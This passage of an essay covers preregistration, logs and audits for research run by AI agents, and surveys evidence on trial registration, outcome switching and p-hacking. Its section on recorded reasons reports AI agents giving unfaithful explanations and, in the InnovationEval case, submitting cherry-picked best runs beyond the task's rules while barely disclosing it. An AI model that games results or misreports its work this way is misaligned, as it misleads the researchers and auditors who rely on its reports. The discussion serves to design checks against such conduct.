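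A shorter document could accompany the full log. *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026) points out that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped. Trattner proposes a short record, kept during the work, that would let others check those choices. AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, and a log that starts when the first analysis runs would miss that decision. But someone has to choose what to leave out of a short record, so it can guide readers through the full log but not replace it.

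Privacy limits how much of a log can be public. A program may print a few rows of data during debugging, and those rows stay in the log file. OpenSAFELY's *Truncated viewing of log files* (2025) describes this as a rare accident that would involve a few patients under pseudonyms. Since December 2025 the platform has nevertheless shown even approved users only the last 10 kilobytes of each log, typically a few hundred lines.

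A platform can publish the code and the list of runs without releasing detailed output. For AI-run studies, it could also let an independent auditor compare unpublished results with the article. The public would have to trust the auditor, but the auditor could see the results, which matter most to an audit and are not in the code.

### Recorded reasons

An agent's log often includes its explanation for each choice, such as why it dropped a group of participants. That explanation may be false even if the agent has no reason to deceive. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which language models' stated reasoning did not always match the process that produced their answers. An agent that excludes some data because the result then looks better could record a plausible justification, and an auditor who relied on it would approve the choice.

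An auditor can instead rely on what the agent did. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe InnovationEval, a 2026 case study in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all. When the researcher removed the selection that went beyond the task's rules, little of the claimed improvement remained. An auditor could find the problem from the list of runs alone, whatever reasons the agents gave.

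A log can also preserve the order of events. If it contains every output the agent read, an auditor can see whether the agent excluded those participants before or after it saw a disappointing result.

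## The case against preregistering exploratory and adaptive research

Unlike a log, a preregistered plan limits an agent's freedom to follow up surprises, because it ties the agent to decisions made before the agent saw the data. Critics object that much good research consists of finding out that the plan was wrong. Some also think that the statistical argument for plans is mistaken, or that researchers can follow a plan exactly and still get the result they want.

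### Weak theories

In the psychology paper *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) reject two common arguments for preregistration: that it solves statistical problems such as multiplicity, and that writing a plan makes people think harder about their theories and methods. They argue that a test result bears on a theory only as far as the statistical model matches the theory. If the match is loose, an exact error rate is of little use, and filling in a plan is unlikely to produce a better theory.

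They instead want theories that are "hard to vary", a phrase from Szollosi and Donkin's *Arrested Theory Development* (2021). Such a theory explains what it should and can't easily be stretched to cover anything else. The idea about political loyalty and mathematics that Gelman and Loken imagined fails this standard, since an effect only in men and an effect only in women would both have fitted it. Szollosi and Donkin think that having so many flexible theories explains psychology's failed replications better than a failure to separate planned from unplanned analysis does.

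They also deny that an explanation is weaker because someone thought of it after seeing the data. Donkin and Szollosi, in *Unpacking the Disagreement*, argue that a good explanation has consequences beyond the observations that prompted it, and existing observations can contradict those consequences. (Physics has a famous example. Einstein's theory of gravity gained support from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades.)

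BETA, the Australian government's behavioural economics team, agrees that a weak theory stays weak however openly researchers test it. But it asks how strong a theory would have to be to settle how to construct the outcome, which outliers to drop and how to handle missing data. Few theories are strong enough to settle all of these choices. No theory of markets determined whether Gao and Xiao's agents should measure trading volume in dollars or in shares, and that choice reversed the sign of the trend. BETA adds that the case for preregistered plans may be stronger when researchers evaluate a policy, because they want to know whether a programme worked and have no theory to test.

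The SIPS conference talk *Even those with strong theories should preregister their studies* (2025) makes the more practical point that few people have the skill and time to determine whether a theory is strong. This is a serious difficulty for AI-run studies because an agent can write a plausible rationale for either result in seconds. Judging the theory without knowing when it was written would therefore take readers a lot of work.

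### Using data twice

Some defenders of preregistration have called it a statistical law that a hypothesis test may use the data only once. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) replies that no such law exists. The ordinary t-test uses the same data to estimate both the average and the spread, and it is valid because statisticians worked out how its statistic behaves when there is no effect. Any other reuse of data can be valid if the behavior of the resulting statistic is worked out in the same way.

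If an analyst checks which of two groups has the higher average and then tests for a difference in that direction only, the usual one-sided cut-off of 1.645 gives a false positive 10% of the time instead of 5%. Raising the cut-off to 1.96 brings the rate back to 5% without preregistration.

Devezer and colleagues compared three procedures in a million simulated repetitions with no real difference between the groups.

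| Procedure | Chance that p falls below a threshold α |
|---|---|
| No plan; the data determine the direction of the test, with a correct adjustment | α |
| The data determine the direction, with no adjustment | 2α |
| A registered test that assumes a normal distribution, applied strictly to data that have another shape | More than α at some thresholds |

The last row is the most awkward for defenders of plans, because the researcher kept every promise and the error rate was still wrong.

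Devezer and colleagues also object that "confirmatory" has at least three meanings in this debate. It can describe an analysis that uses formal tests, one that somebody registered, or one whose error rates are correct. Analyses often meet one of these definitions but not the others. Rubin (2025) likewise notes that neither statistics nor philosophy of science has an agreed formal definition of the distinction between confirmatory and exploratory work. Devezer and colleagues argue that an honest "exploratory" label does not excuse unreliable statistics. Repeated misuse of tests can generate endless patterns, most of them meaningless. An agent that runs 300 careless analyses therefore learns little, even if it honestly labels them exploratory.

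*The Torture of Straw Men*, a critical reply to Devezer and colleagues, accuses them of attacking straw men. Even if their mathematics is right, their remedy requires a precise account of how the data influenced the analysis. In Gelman and Loken's notation, somebody has to know φ(y) for data that never occurred. Human analysts can't provide this account, and Devezer and colleagues acknowledge that turning the theory into usable tools takes intensive work.

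It may be feasible for an agent to repeat its whole search on shuffled data. Suppose the agent searches freely through data from a randomized trial and reports its smallest p-value. Someone could shuffle the treatment labels to make 19 false datasets and have the agent repeat the search on each. If the treatment does nothing, the real dataset has no more than a one in 20 chance of producing the smallest p-value of all, so the result is significant at the 5% level if it does. At the median price Gao and Xiao paid per run, all 20 runs would cost about $63. The test is invalid if the agent can recognise the real data, perhaps from a published article, or if the user repeats the whole procedure until the result is significant.

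### The cost of a complete plan

Economists have raised a more practical objection. In *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, Benjamin Olken (2015) points out that in a typical paper, the answer to each question determines what to ask next. If each of five successive steps has three possible results, a complete plan has to cover 3^5 = 243 sequences. Olken thought that requiring such plans for every paper would make papers simpler and less nuanced, though he saw real advantages in fixing a few main outcomes and specifications in advance.

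In the same journal issue, Lucas Coffman and Muriel Niederle (2015), in *Pre-analysis Plans Have Limited Upside, Especially Where Replications Are Feasible*, preferred to put the effort into repeating experiments. They calculated that three to five replications would correct very inaccurate beliefs, even if the people running them were somewhat biased. Replication suits laboratory experiments but helps much less with a recession or an old survey, which nobody can run again. An AI agent doesn't change this, because it makes analysis easier but doesn't supply new observations.

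### Choosing the plan for its result

Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (2026), argues that findings would continue to conflict even under an ideal plan that left no discretion. Researchers can "pre-hack" by choosing a design and analysis before registration because they are likely to give a publishable result. Someone who expects the largest effects in unusual patients can register a least-squares analysis, which gives outliers a lot of weight. Researchers testing a drug can also choose to compare it with a sugar pill, which tends to make the drug look better than a placebo that mimics its side effects would.

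Journals favor novel work, so teams have a reason to register designs that differ from those already in print. The literature can then accumulate contradictory results even if each study has a correct error rate. Even without such incentives, if 20 honest teams test a treatment that does nothing, about one should get a false positive at the 5% significance threshold.

Part of this argument concerns a problem other than false findings. If a company enrols only the patients most likely to benefit, the effect may be real in those patients, and readers can see from the public plan whom the trial covered. The 20 teams do create a multiplicity problem, but readers can at least count them in a register. Maziarz replies that counting isn't enough, because results vary between designs by more than chance would produce. An AI agent makes pre-hacking easier because it can try hundreds of analyses on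 older public data before registering one.

### A sensible plan that fails at once

Some research is hard to plan because each step depends on how the previous one went wrong. In the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency*, a cognitive scientist who builds computer models of learning and reasoning describes reservations about preregistration. The candidate models may come from quite different families, and a modeller often learns which to try next from the errors of the last one. Checking a result is hard to plan for much the same reason. *You must tug that thread*, also from the Society, argues that good analysts look for reasons to doubt their findings, including some they couldn't have thought of beforehand.

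Unfamiliar data cause the same problem. Suppose an agent has to compare blood glucose in 1,000 patients, 500 on each of two drugs with the same effect. Its registered plan is to exclude any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean and then run a t-test. Most readings are around 100 milligrams per decilitre, with a standard deviation of 15. However, one hospital recorded the readings of its 100 patients in millimoles per litre, in which 100 milligrams per decilitre is about 5.5. Of those patients, 75 received drug A and 25 received drug B.

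Mixing units raises the overall standard deviation to about 32. Three standard deviations below the mean is now below zero, so the exclusion rule removes none of the wrong values. Patients on drug A appear to have glucose more than 9 milligrams lower on average, with p around 0.000002. An agent that follows the plan reports a very convincing false finding.

A simple chart of the readings would have shown two separate clumps. When the agent multiplies the low readings by 18 to convert them, nearly all the difference disappears.

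The case also shows why defenders of preregistered plans worry about freedom in the analysis. The agent could convert the readings, drop the hospital or adjust for it statistically. If nobody recorded which machine used which unit, a reading of 25 could be dangerously low (in milligrams) or dangerously high (in millimoles). An agent that tries each repair, compares the drugs each time and then picks a repair is doing a specification search.

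### Plans that leave room for surprises

The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends preregistration because it lets other people judge how severe a test was. A severe test is one that would probably have exposed a claim as false if it were false. Lakens (2024) grants that other procedures could also allow this, and that one could trust scientists who mention no flexible analysis. But he thinks science should let peers check a claim without having to trust the scientists who made it.

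Rubin objects that a plan helps readers judge severity only when it allows no deviations. The glucose study suggests this is too strict. The corrected analysis is a much better test than the registered one, and any reader can confirm from the file that the units differ, whichever drug the correction favours. A reported deviation is harder to judge when the reason for it is subjective, such as dropping a hospital for poor record-keeping. Lakens's demand for something checkable is especially reasonable when the analyst is an AI agent. But a log kept by the platform or a withheld dataset would also meet that demand, so the argument supports transparency more than plans in particular.

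Decision rules, which Nosek and colleagues recommend, only handle problems that somebody foresaw. A rule about mixed units would have saved the glucose study, but few people would have written one. A rule about procedure can also handle some unforeseen problems. The plan could require the agent to clean the table with the drug column removed, save the cleaned table, and only then restore the column and run the test. The agent could chart the readings and choose any repair, but it couldn't base that choice on which drug the repair favoured. This doesn't help when the surprise is in the test result, such as a benefit that appears only in older patients.

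Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Jann Spiess (2019), in *Augmenting Pre-Analysis Plans with Machine Learning*, propose fixing what the hypothesis specifies and leaving the rest, such as the choice of control variables, to a named algorithm. The algorithm uses the data to make these choices, but follows a rule set in advance. They found that this loses little statistical power at worst and can gain a good deal. In the glucose study, an algorithm that selected the hospital as a control would have removed the false difference without anyone having to notice the units, provided the table recorded the hospital.

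Another option is to explore one part of the data, then write a plan for analyzing the rest. In *Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries*, Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder (2017) calculated that an improved version of this method finds 90% of what the best possible pre-analysis plan would find when all the hypotheses are equally promising. The loss is small because the final test covers fewer hypotheses and so needs a milder correction. Under the Bonferroni method, testing 50 hypotheses requires p ≤ 0.001 for each, but if exploration reduces them to three, the threshold rises to about 0.017. Anderson and Magruder also suggest a hybrid, in which researchers register their most important and likely hypotheses and use the split for the others.

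Splitting the data would help the glucose study if the agent noticed the mistake in the units while exploring. If it didn't, both halves would contain the mistake, and the false difference would typically have p below 0.001 in each.

Plans for predictive models can leave even more open. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Jake Hofman and colleagues (2023) offer a lightweight template and try it in a qualitative study with machine-learning researchers. Such a plan can fix what the model must predict, how to measure success and when to open the test data, and leave the modeller free to try anything before then. This answers much of the objection from model builders, at least where prediction is the goal. But someone who wants to know why people reason as they do may reject a model that predicts well, for reasons that no score measures. *Preregistration in diverse contexts* provides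 a template for the narrower task of applying an existing cognitive model to new data.

### Research as fuzz testing

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* that agents should search without a fixed plan and be tested against protected evidence only at the end. They base this on fuzz testing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program many altered inputs to find one that exposes a bug. Because most inputs expose nothing, the fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new parts and alters them again. This measure, called coverage, guides the search, while a separate check determines whether a bug has occurred.

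They think research agents need the same separation. An easily obtained signal of progress, such as whether an experiment ruled out an explanation, should guide the next experiment but never count as proof, because an agent that pursues any score will learn to inflate it. The final conclusion has to rest on a hidden test, a replication or other evidence that the search could not exploit.

He and colleagues tried the guidance part on DiscoverPhysics, a set of simulated worlds in which an agent designs experiments to find a hidden law. After each experiment, they showed the agent how badly its current law fitted the data it had collected and which conditions it had not yet explored. In a world with three hidden kinds of particle, the agent fitted twelve successive laws. In the fourth round it found that the misfit was far larger than the noise, and it began to test whether the particles differed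 in kind instead of collecting more similar data. It correctly identified all three kinds, and its explanation scored 1.0. Without this feedback, the same agent's explanation scored 0.4, below the pass mark of 0.75, although its predictions were accurate enough to pass.

No one could have listed those twelve laws in advance. But the example compares only two runs, and He and colleagues present it as proof that the approach can work, not as an evaluation. The example also concerns guidance, and their prediction that protected evidence will reduce false discoveries is one of three they have proposed for controlled tests but not yet tested.

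The analogy with fuzzing doesn't hold for the verdict. When a fuzzer reports a crash, an engineer can usually reproduce it by running the same input again, so a million inputs that caused no crash cast no doubt on the one that did. A false claim can pass a test on sequestered data by luck, so the number of failed claims matters. He and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether the agent sees the verdict. In one of their diagrams the verdict goes back to guide the search, and in another it is kept out of the search. If the agent does see the verdict, their scheme needs a limit on how often it can ask for one.

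They also accept that a human still has to declare the research problem, since their method does not cover an agent that redefines the question or what counts as a discovery. If an agent could change either after seeing the verdict, it could turn almost any result into a success, so their scheme keeps a small preregistered core.

### Questions of fact

Defenders of preregistration, of withheld data and of complete logs disagree with each other and with these critics partly over values, such as how much to trust researchers. They also make different predictions, and other fields have already tried much of what they propose.

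- Did clinical trials report fewer false benefits once researchers had to register them? Maziarz's argument implies that some of the bias would move into the design.
- Do plans reduce p-hacking in psychology and economics, or do authors write vague plans and depart from them? Szollosi and colleagues expect little improvement without better theories.
- Can analysts find and repair mistakes while the result stays hidden? Cleaning the glucose table without its drug column assumes that they can.
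- Is a test on independent data enough by itself, with no plan for the search that came before? Coffman and Niederle lean towards yes where replication is feasible, and so do He and colleagues for searches by AI agents.
- Can statisticians use a complete log to correct a p-value? The mathematics in Devezer and colleagues' paper offers some hope, but Gelman's objection was that a log omits the analyses an agent would have run on different data.
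- Does a public register still tell readers anything when automated systems can file plans by the thousand?

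## Does registering clinical trials reduce false positive results?

Researchers have had to register clinical trials for about two decades, so there is a long record to examine. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register run by the US government, opened in 2000. Journals in the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors would consider a trial that began on or after 1 July 2005 for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The FDA Amendments Act, a 2007 US law, extended the legal duty to register to more trials and required sponsors to post the results of many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov.

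Most studies of registration rules count positive results, meaning trials in which the treatment did significantly better on the primary outcome, the main measure of whether it worked. This count includes both true and false positives, so it can fall because researchers have stopped choosing outcomes that favor the treatment or because newer treatments improve less on existing ones.

### Large heart trials before and after 2000

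In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later teams had registered their trials before publishing, and none of the earlier teams had.

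Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. Kaplan and Irvin argue that if those teams had not declared a primary outcome, they might have presented this benefit as the main result. The later trials could then have looked about as successful as the older ones. If none of the 12 overlaps with the two successes, 14 of the 25 trials (56%) would have appeared successful.

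This shows that the later teams could have switched outcomes, which is unsurprising because large trials measure many things. It does not show that the older teams did switch, although they had room to, since 7 of the 30 older papers did not identify a primary outcome.

The older trials may also have measured outcomes that were easier to improve. Many used a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing any heart attacks. Grouping Kaplan and Irvin's listed trials by type of outcome gives these counts.

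| Primary outcome | Benefit, published before 2000 | Benefit, published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate measures | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| Deaths, heart attacks, strokes and other clinical events | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| All trials | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

More than half of the older successes were on surrogate outcomes, but these don't explain the drop. The success rate on clinical events alone still fell from half to about one in 20. If the underlying rates had been equal, a gap at least that wide would occur about three times in 1,000.

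Changes in treatment are harder to rule out. Kaplan and Irvin found that about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later treatments did not face tougher comparisons in that sense. But they accept that routine heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less to add. The treatments differed too, and at least eight of the later trials tested hormones, vitamins or omega-3 fats. Five of the older trials found a significant reduction in deaths from all causes, and none of the later ones did. Researchers can leave a mortality result out of a paper, but they can't easily redefine death, so some of the older treatments probably did work better. (The pooled effect on deaths was null in both periods, however.)

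The timing also fits poorly with a simple effect of registration. Of the 25 later trials, 18 started before 2000, so their teams could not have registered on ClinicalTrials.gov at the outset. Only one of those 18 found a benefit. If success rates fell because researchers had to commit to an outcome before starting, these 18 trials should have found benefits more often, as the older trials did. Registering partway through could still have tied a team to an outcome before it saw the results, but a strict protocol could have done the same. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers initiated most of the older ones.

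The sample contains no unregistered trials from the later period, so nobody can separate the effect of registration from the effects of everything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their study cannot establish a cause.

### Registered and unregistered trials from the same period

In *Association between trial registration and positive study findings*, Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017) avoided the problem of changes over time by studying 1,122 randomized trials from all areas of medicine that were published in the same month, December 2012.

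| When the team registered | Trials with a positive result |
|---|---|
| Never | 322 of 529 (60.9%) |
| Before the trial started, or within a month | 115 of 220 (52.3%) |
| Later | 194 of 373 (52.0%) |

After adjustment for sample size, funding and other features, registered trials were 13% less likely than unregistered ones to have positive results (95% confidence interval 2% to 22%). But trials registered late had almost exactly the same share of positive results as those registered on time. If early commitment were what prevented false positives, the late trials should have had more positive results, because a team that registers late may already know something about its data when it names an outcome.

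A more likely explanation is that teams that register their trials differ from teams that don't. The registered trials were larger, more often ran at several centres, and far more often stated a primary outcome. Odutayo and colleagues concluded there was little evidence of a difference due to registration.

The study took each trial's primary outcome from the published article, so a trial counted as positive if its researchers had registered one outcome and published a more favourable one. The study tests whether registration changes what researchers publish, and its result would look the same if researchers registered properly and then ignored what they had registered.

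In *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) compared trials within 32 groups that reviewers had already put together, each covering similar treatments for the same condition. Trials registered late or never tended to show larger benefits. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without treatment, was 19% lower in those trials on average. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 2% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also reflect trial size or quality, because there were too few trials to separate their effects from that of registration.

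*Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* found significant primary outcomes in similar shares of registered and unregistered acupuncture trials (52.7% and 55.9%). Trials registered in advance had significant outcomes slightly more often than the rest (57.8% against 51.4%), but the difference was well within chance. If registration does reduce the share of positive results, the effect is probably much smaller than the drop in the heart trials.

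### Which results get published

Registration might do more to keep negative results from going unpublished than to change the results themselves. Chong, Imberger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The relationship between study findings and publication outcome in anesthesia research*, using summaries of randomized trials presented at the American Society of Anesthesiologists' annual meetings. Researchers often present a trial there before they know whether a journal will accept it, so the summaries include many trials that were never published in a journal. The team compared 1,052 summaries from 2001–2004, before the editors' rule, with 1,049 from 2010–2016.

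| | 2001–2004 | 2010–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a positive result | 73% | 72% |
| Positive trials that reached a journal | 58% | 53% |
| Null trials that reached a journal | 41% | 47% |

The share of positive results hardly changed, but positive trials' advantage in getting published shrank. Their odds of publication had been 2.01 times those of null trials, and this ratio fell to 1.28.

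Most of these researchers did not follow the rule, which makes it hard to credit directly. In *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* (Chong, Imberger and colleagues, 2022), the same group had already looked up the later trials in the registers and found that only 21% of the teams had registered in advance. Of those teams' trials, 67% were positive, compared with 73% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chong and colleagues suggest that the rule may have worked indirectly, by discouraging people from running small, weak trials. The number of randomized trials presented did fall by about 14 a year, but rising costs could also have caused that.

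### The p-values on the register

Sponsors must post many trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov, so the register includes results that no journal editor has selected. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) analysed 12,621 p-values for primary outcomes from 4,977 drug trials on the register. Published p-values in several fields cluster just below 0.05, a sign of p-hacking, but the study found no such cluster in the register.

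Companies test a drug on a fairly small group in phase II and on a larger one in phase III, which largely decides whether regulators approve it. In industry trials, the share of significant results rose from 45.7% in phase II to 70.6% in phase III. This looked suspicious, but much of the rise occurs because companies drop drugs that do badly in phase II. Adda and colleagues estimated how much by linking the two phases drug by drug.

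For the ten largest companies, selectively advancing promising drugs from phase II to phase III explained nearly all of the rise in significant results between the two phases. For smaller companies, about 18 of the 26 percentage points of that rise remained unexplained, and the number of phase III results jumped abruptly at the significance threshold. Adda and colleagues read this as a sign that some small companies withhold disappointing results. They suggest that a small firm may have more to gain from a favourable result and less reputation to lose.

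This is fairly good evidence that manipulation at the 0.05 threshold is not widespread among results posted on the register. It is weaker evidence that registration is the reason, because nobody has a similar collection of p-values from before the law.

### Outcome switching

Outcome switching means reporting a different primary outcome from the one registered. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 studies that had looked for it by comparing published articles with trial registers. The median study found a discrepancy in the primary outcome in 31% of trials. Among studies that looked only at outcomes registered in advance, the median was 41%.

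The later and larger *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 such checks covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a primary-outcome discrepancy, and found no clear change by year of publication. Results varied so much between checks that a new one could plausibly find a discrepancy in anywhere from 10% to 68% of studies.

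Some of these changes are harmless, such as replacing a faulty measure before anyone has seen the results. In the studies that Jones and colleagues reviewed, a median of half the changes favoured a significant result, but nobody could tell whether many of the changes did so because the article omitted the original outcome.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, examined whether trials that switch primary outcomes report larger effects. Of 389 registered trials, 130 had changed a primary outcome, most often by dropping the registered one or failing to label it as primary. Reported effects were on average 16% larger in these trials than in those without a change. But when the researchers left out trials with more than two treatment groups, the difference shrank to 4%, which could easily be due to chance. It is therefore unclear how much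 switching inflates the results of two-group trials.

### Fifty-eight letters to the editor

In late 2015 an Oxford group tried to correct misreported trial outcomes as they appeared. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks with their protocols or register entries. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to report their planned outcomes and explain any changes. The group sent the journal a letter whenever a trial broke that rule.

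| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

The group found fault with 58 of the 67 trials (87%), but only 13 failed to report a primary outcome, so the 87% figure overstates the problems with the main results. Most of the faults concerned secondary outcomes and undisclosed new ones. Authors reported just over half of the secondary outcomes and added an average of more than five new outcomes per trial without saying so. The *New England Journal of Medicine* drew 20 letters despite an almost perfect record on primary outcomes.

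Even so, the journals' replies suggest that editors did not see the comparison as their job. Two journals rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed most of its letters, after an average delay of 150 days, and the *BMJ* posted its letters as online comments and formally corrected one trial. Editors told the group that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be wrong, and one reply quoted in *COMPare* called pre-specification "not an altar at which to worship". These objections did not address the complaint, because the group had counted any openly declared change as correct reporting.

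### What registration prevents and what it reveals

Registration makes switched outcomes and unpublished trials visible but does not prevent them. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026) reach the same view in their literature review, *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, and the recent studies they describe suggest that the problem persists. One team found selective reporting of at least one outcome in 72 of 82 registered trials from 2020–2022. Authors tended to drop or demote null results and to add or promote positive ones.

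Another team found less of this bias. It sampled 600 trials from Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on medical treatments, and judged 110 of the 123 it could assess to be free of the bias in the primary outcome. It could not assess the rest because it found no register entry or protocol for them.

Registry entries are also less useful when they are vague. Prieto and colleagues describe a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a very large benefit, to 0.94, almost none, and the p-value ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. A team that had registered only "bleeding" could have reported any of the eight without appearing to switch outcomes.

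Without enforcement, a breach may be visible but has no consequences for the researchers. The editors' rule is a strong sanction in principle, because a journal can refuse a trial registered late. Where journals don't apply it, researchers ignore it, as most of the anaesthetists did. Compliance is better in some fields. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found that 249 of 362 trials in gastroenterology and liver journals from 2017–2021 (69%) had been registered in advance, but Prieto and colleagues give a figure of 23% for trials of exercise for chronic back pain.

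*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* mentions a trial in which medical journals sent peer reviewers each study's registration details, with no effect on discrepancies. Giving people this information does not seem to be enough. Somebody probably has to be responsible for comparing the registration with the article, and have the power to hold up the article until the two match or the authors explain the difference.

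Doing that work by hand took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. Software could do much of it if register entries gave the measure, time point and test in a fixed format, as the plans in the CONFIRM system for brain scans do. Adda and colleagues think current enforcement is too weak to fully discipline reporting, but warn that stricter rules could discourage companies from running trials.

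### Evidence that would settle the question

The quickest test would be to check the heart institute's grant files and protocols, which should show which outcome each of the 30 older teams planned as primary. Outcome switching cannot explain the later drop if the 17 successes were on the planned outcomes, but Kaplan and Irvin's explanation becomes much stronger if many were on outcomes chosen afterwards.

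Odutayo and colleagues recommend a similar approach for newer trials, comparing registered and unregistered ones on the outcomes in their original protocols. Researchers could compare trials that began in June 2005 with those that began in July 2005, on either side of the editors' deadline, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. But the editors also told teams with trials already under way to register by 13 September 2005, so this would compare early registration with late registration rather than with none.

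Researchers can no longer easily randomize trials to go unregistered, but journals could randomize enforcement. They could send a random half of the trial reports they receive to a checker who can insist on corrections, handle the rest as usual, and compare how many primary outcomes are positive in the published versions. Even a clear drop would not show that the missing positives had been false, so researchers would also have to see how many positive results from each group hold up in later, larger trials.

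## Does preregistration reduce p-hacking in psychology and economics?

Registering a clinical trial mainly commits researchers to the outcomes they will measure, but preregistering a psychology study usually means specifying the analysis too, which should leave less room for p-hacking. Economists use both approaches. The American Economic Association (AEA) runs a register for randomized trials that requires only a brief description of each study, but researchers can attach a full pre-analysis plan, and about half do.

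### Positive results in psychology

The largest difference appears with Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

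Good hypotheses can't explain why 96% of the ordinary articles reported positive results. Even if every hypothesis had been true, tests with 90% power would have supported only about 90% of them, and few psychology studies have that much power. Many null results must therefore have gone unpublished or been turned into positive ones.

P-hacking need not be the reason, though. Suppose half of all hypotheses are true and the tests have 80% power, so that 42.5% of studies find support. If researchers publish all of those studies but only 3% of the others, about 96% of published studies will be positive without any p-hacking. Registered Reports deal with unpublished null results and p-hacking together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Also, 41 of the 71 Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers often repeat a study because they doubt it. In half of the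 30 that tested something new, the results supported the first hypothesis.

Van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The comparison covers ordinary preregistration, in which the journal decides whether to publish after seeing the results. The preregistered studies did not have a smaller share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors, but they had larger samples and more of them reported a power calculation.

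The larger samples make the share of positive results harder to interpret, because higher power produces more true positives, which could hide a fall in false ones. The preregistered studies had also earned either a journal's preregistration badge or a prize for publishing preregistered work, so they had all been accepted by editors who could see the results. If journals mostly accept positive findings, preregistered and other published studies will have similar shares of positive results even when preregistration has changed how studies are conducted. The comparison is decent evidence that published, preregistered findings are no less likely to be positive than other published findings, but only weak evidence that preregistration has no effect on p-hacking.

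### Departures from the plan

Preregistration can also fail because researchers don't follow the plans they registered. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies published with a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none.

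Most of the departures from the preregistered plans concerned sample size, rules for excluding participants, and the statistical analysis, all of which leave room for p-hacking. However, Claesen and colleagues did not show that the departures favoured significant results, and the studies were among the first in the field to be preregistered, when researchers had little experience of writing plans. Most readers probably took the preregistration badge to mean more than that a plan existed.

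### A retracted study of replicability

Repeating studies is a better test for false findings than counting positive results, which is indirect. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko and colleagues (2023) reported that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects using large samples, preregistration and open methods, and then repeated one another's studies. They said that 86% of the repeat studies gave a significant result in the expected direction, compared with about half in earlier replication projects.

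*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the article in September 2024. The authors had stated that they preregistered their analyses, but they had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind their main claim about replicability. The editors were also concerned that the authors had chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data, and that the article misstated what the project was originally meant to test. Reviewers had not noticed before publication that the plans covered the individual experiments but not the analysis that combined them.

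Even a faultless version would have provided little evidence about preregistration in particular, because the laboratories used all the recommended practices at once and had no comparison group that left one out. Large samples alone might have produced the high rate.

### Bunching above the threshold

Economists have looked for signs of p-hacking in published z-statistics. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a result is significant at the 5% level if the absolute value of z is above 1.96. This threshold is a convention, so if researchers published every result, roughly as many should fall just below it as just above it. An analyst who gets 1.90, drops a few outliers and then gets 2.00 has moved one result across the threshold. If many analysts do this, the distribution of published z-statistics will have a dip just below 1.96 and a bump just above it.

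Journals can create similar bunching by rejecting papers whose results just miss significance, so bunching doesn't distinguish p-hacking from publication bias. Bunching also reveals only small adjustments. The best of 100 independent tests with no real effects typically has a z of about 2.7, which is too far above 1.96 to add to the bunching. An AI agent that searched that widely could p-hack without leaving this trace.

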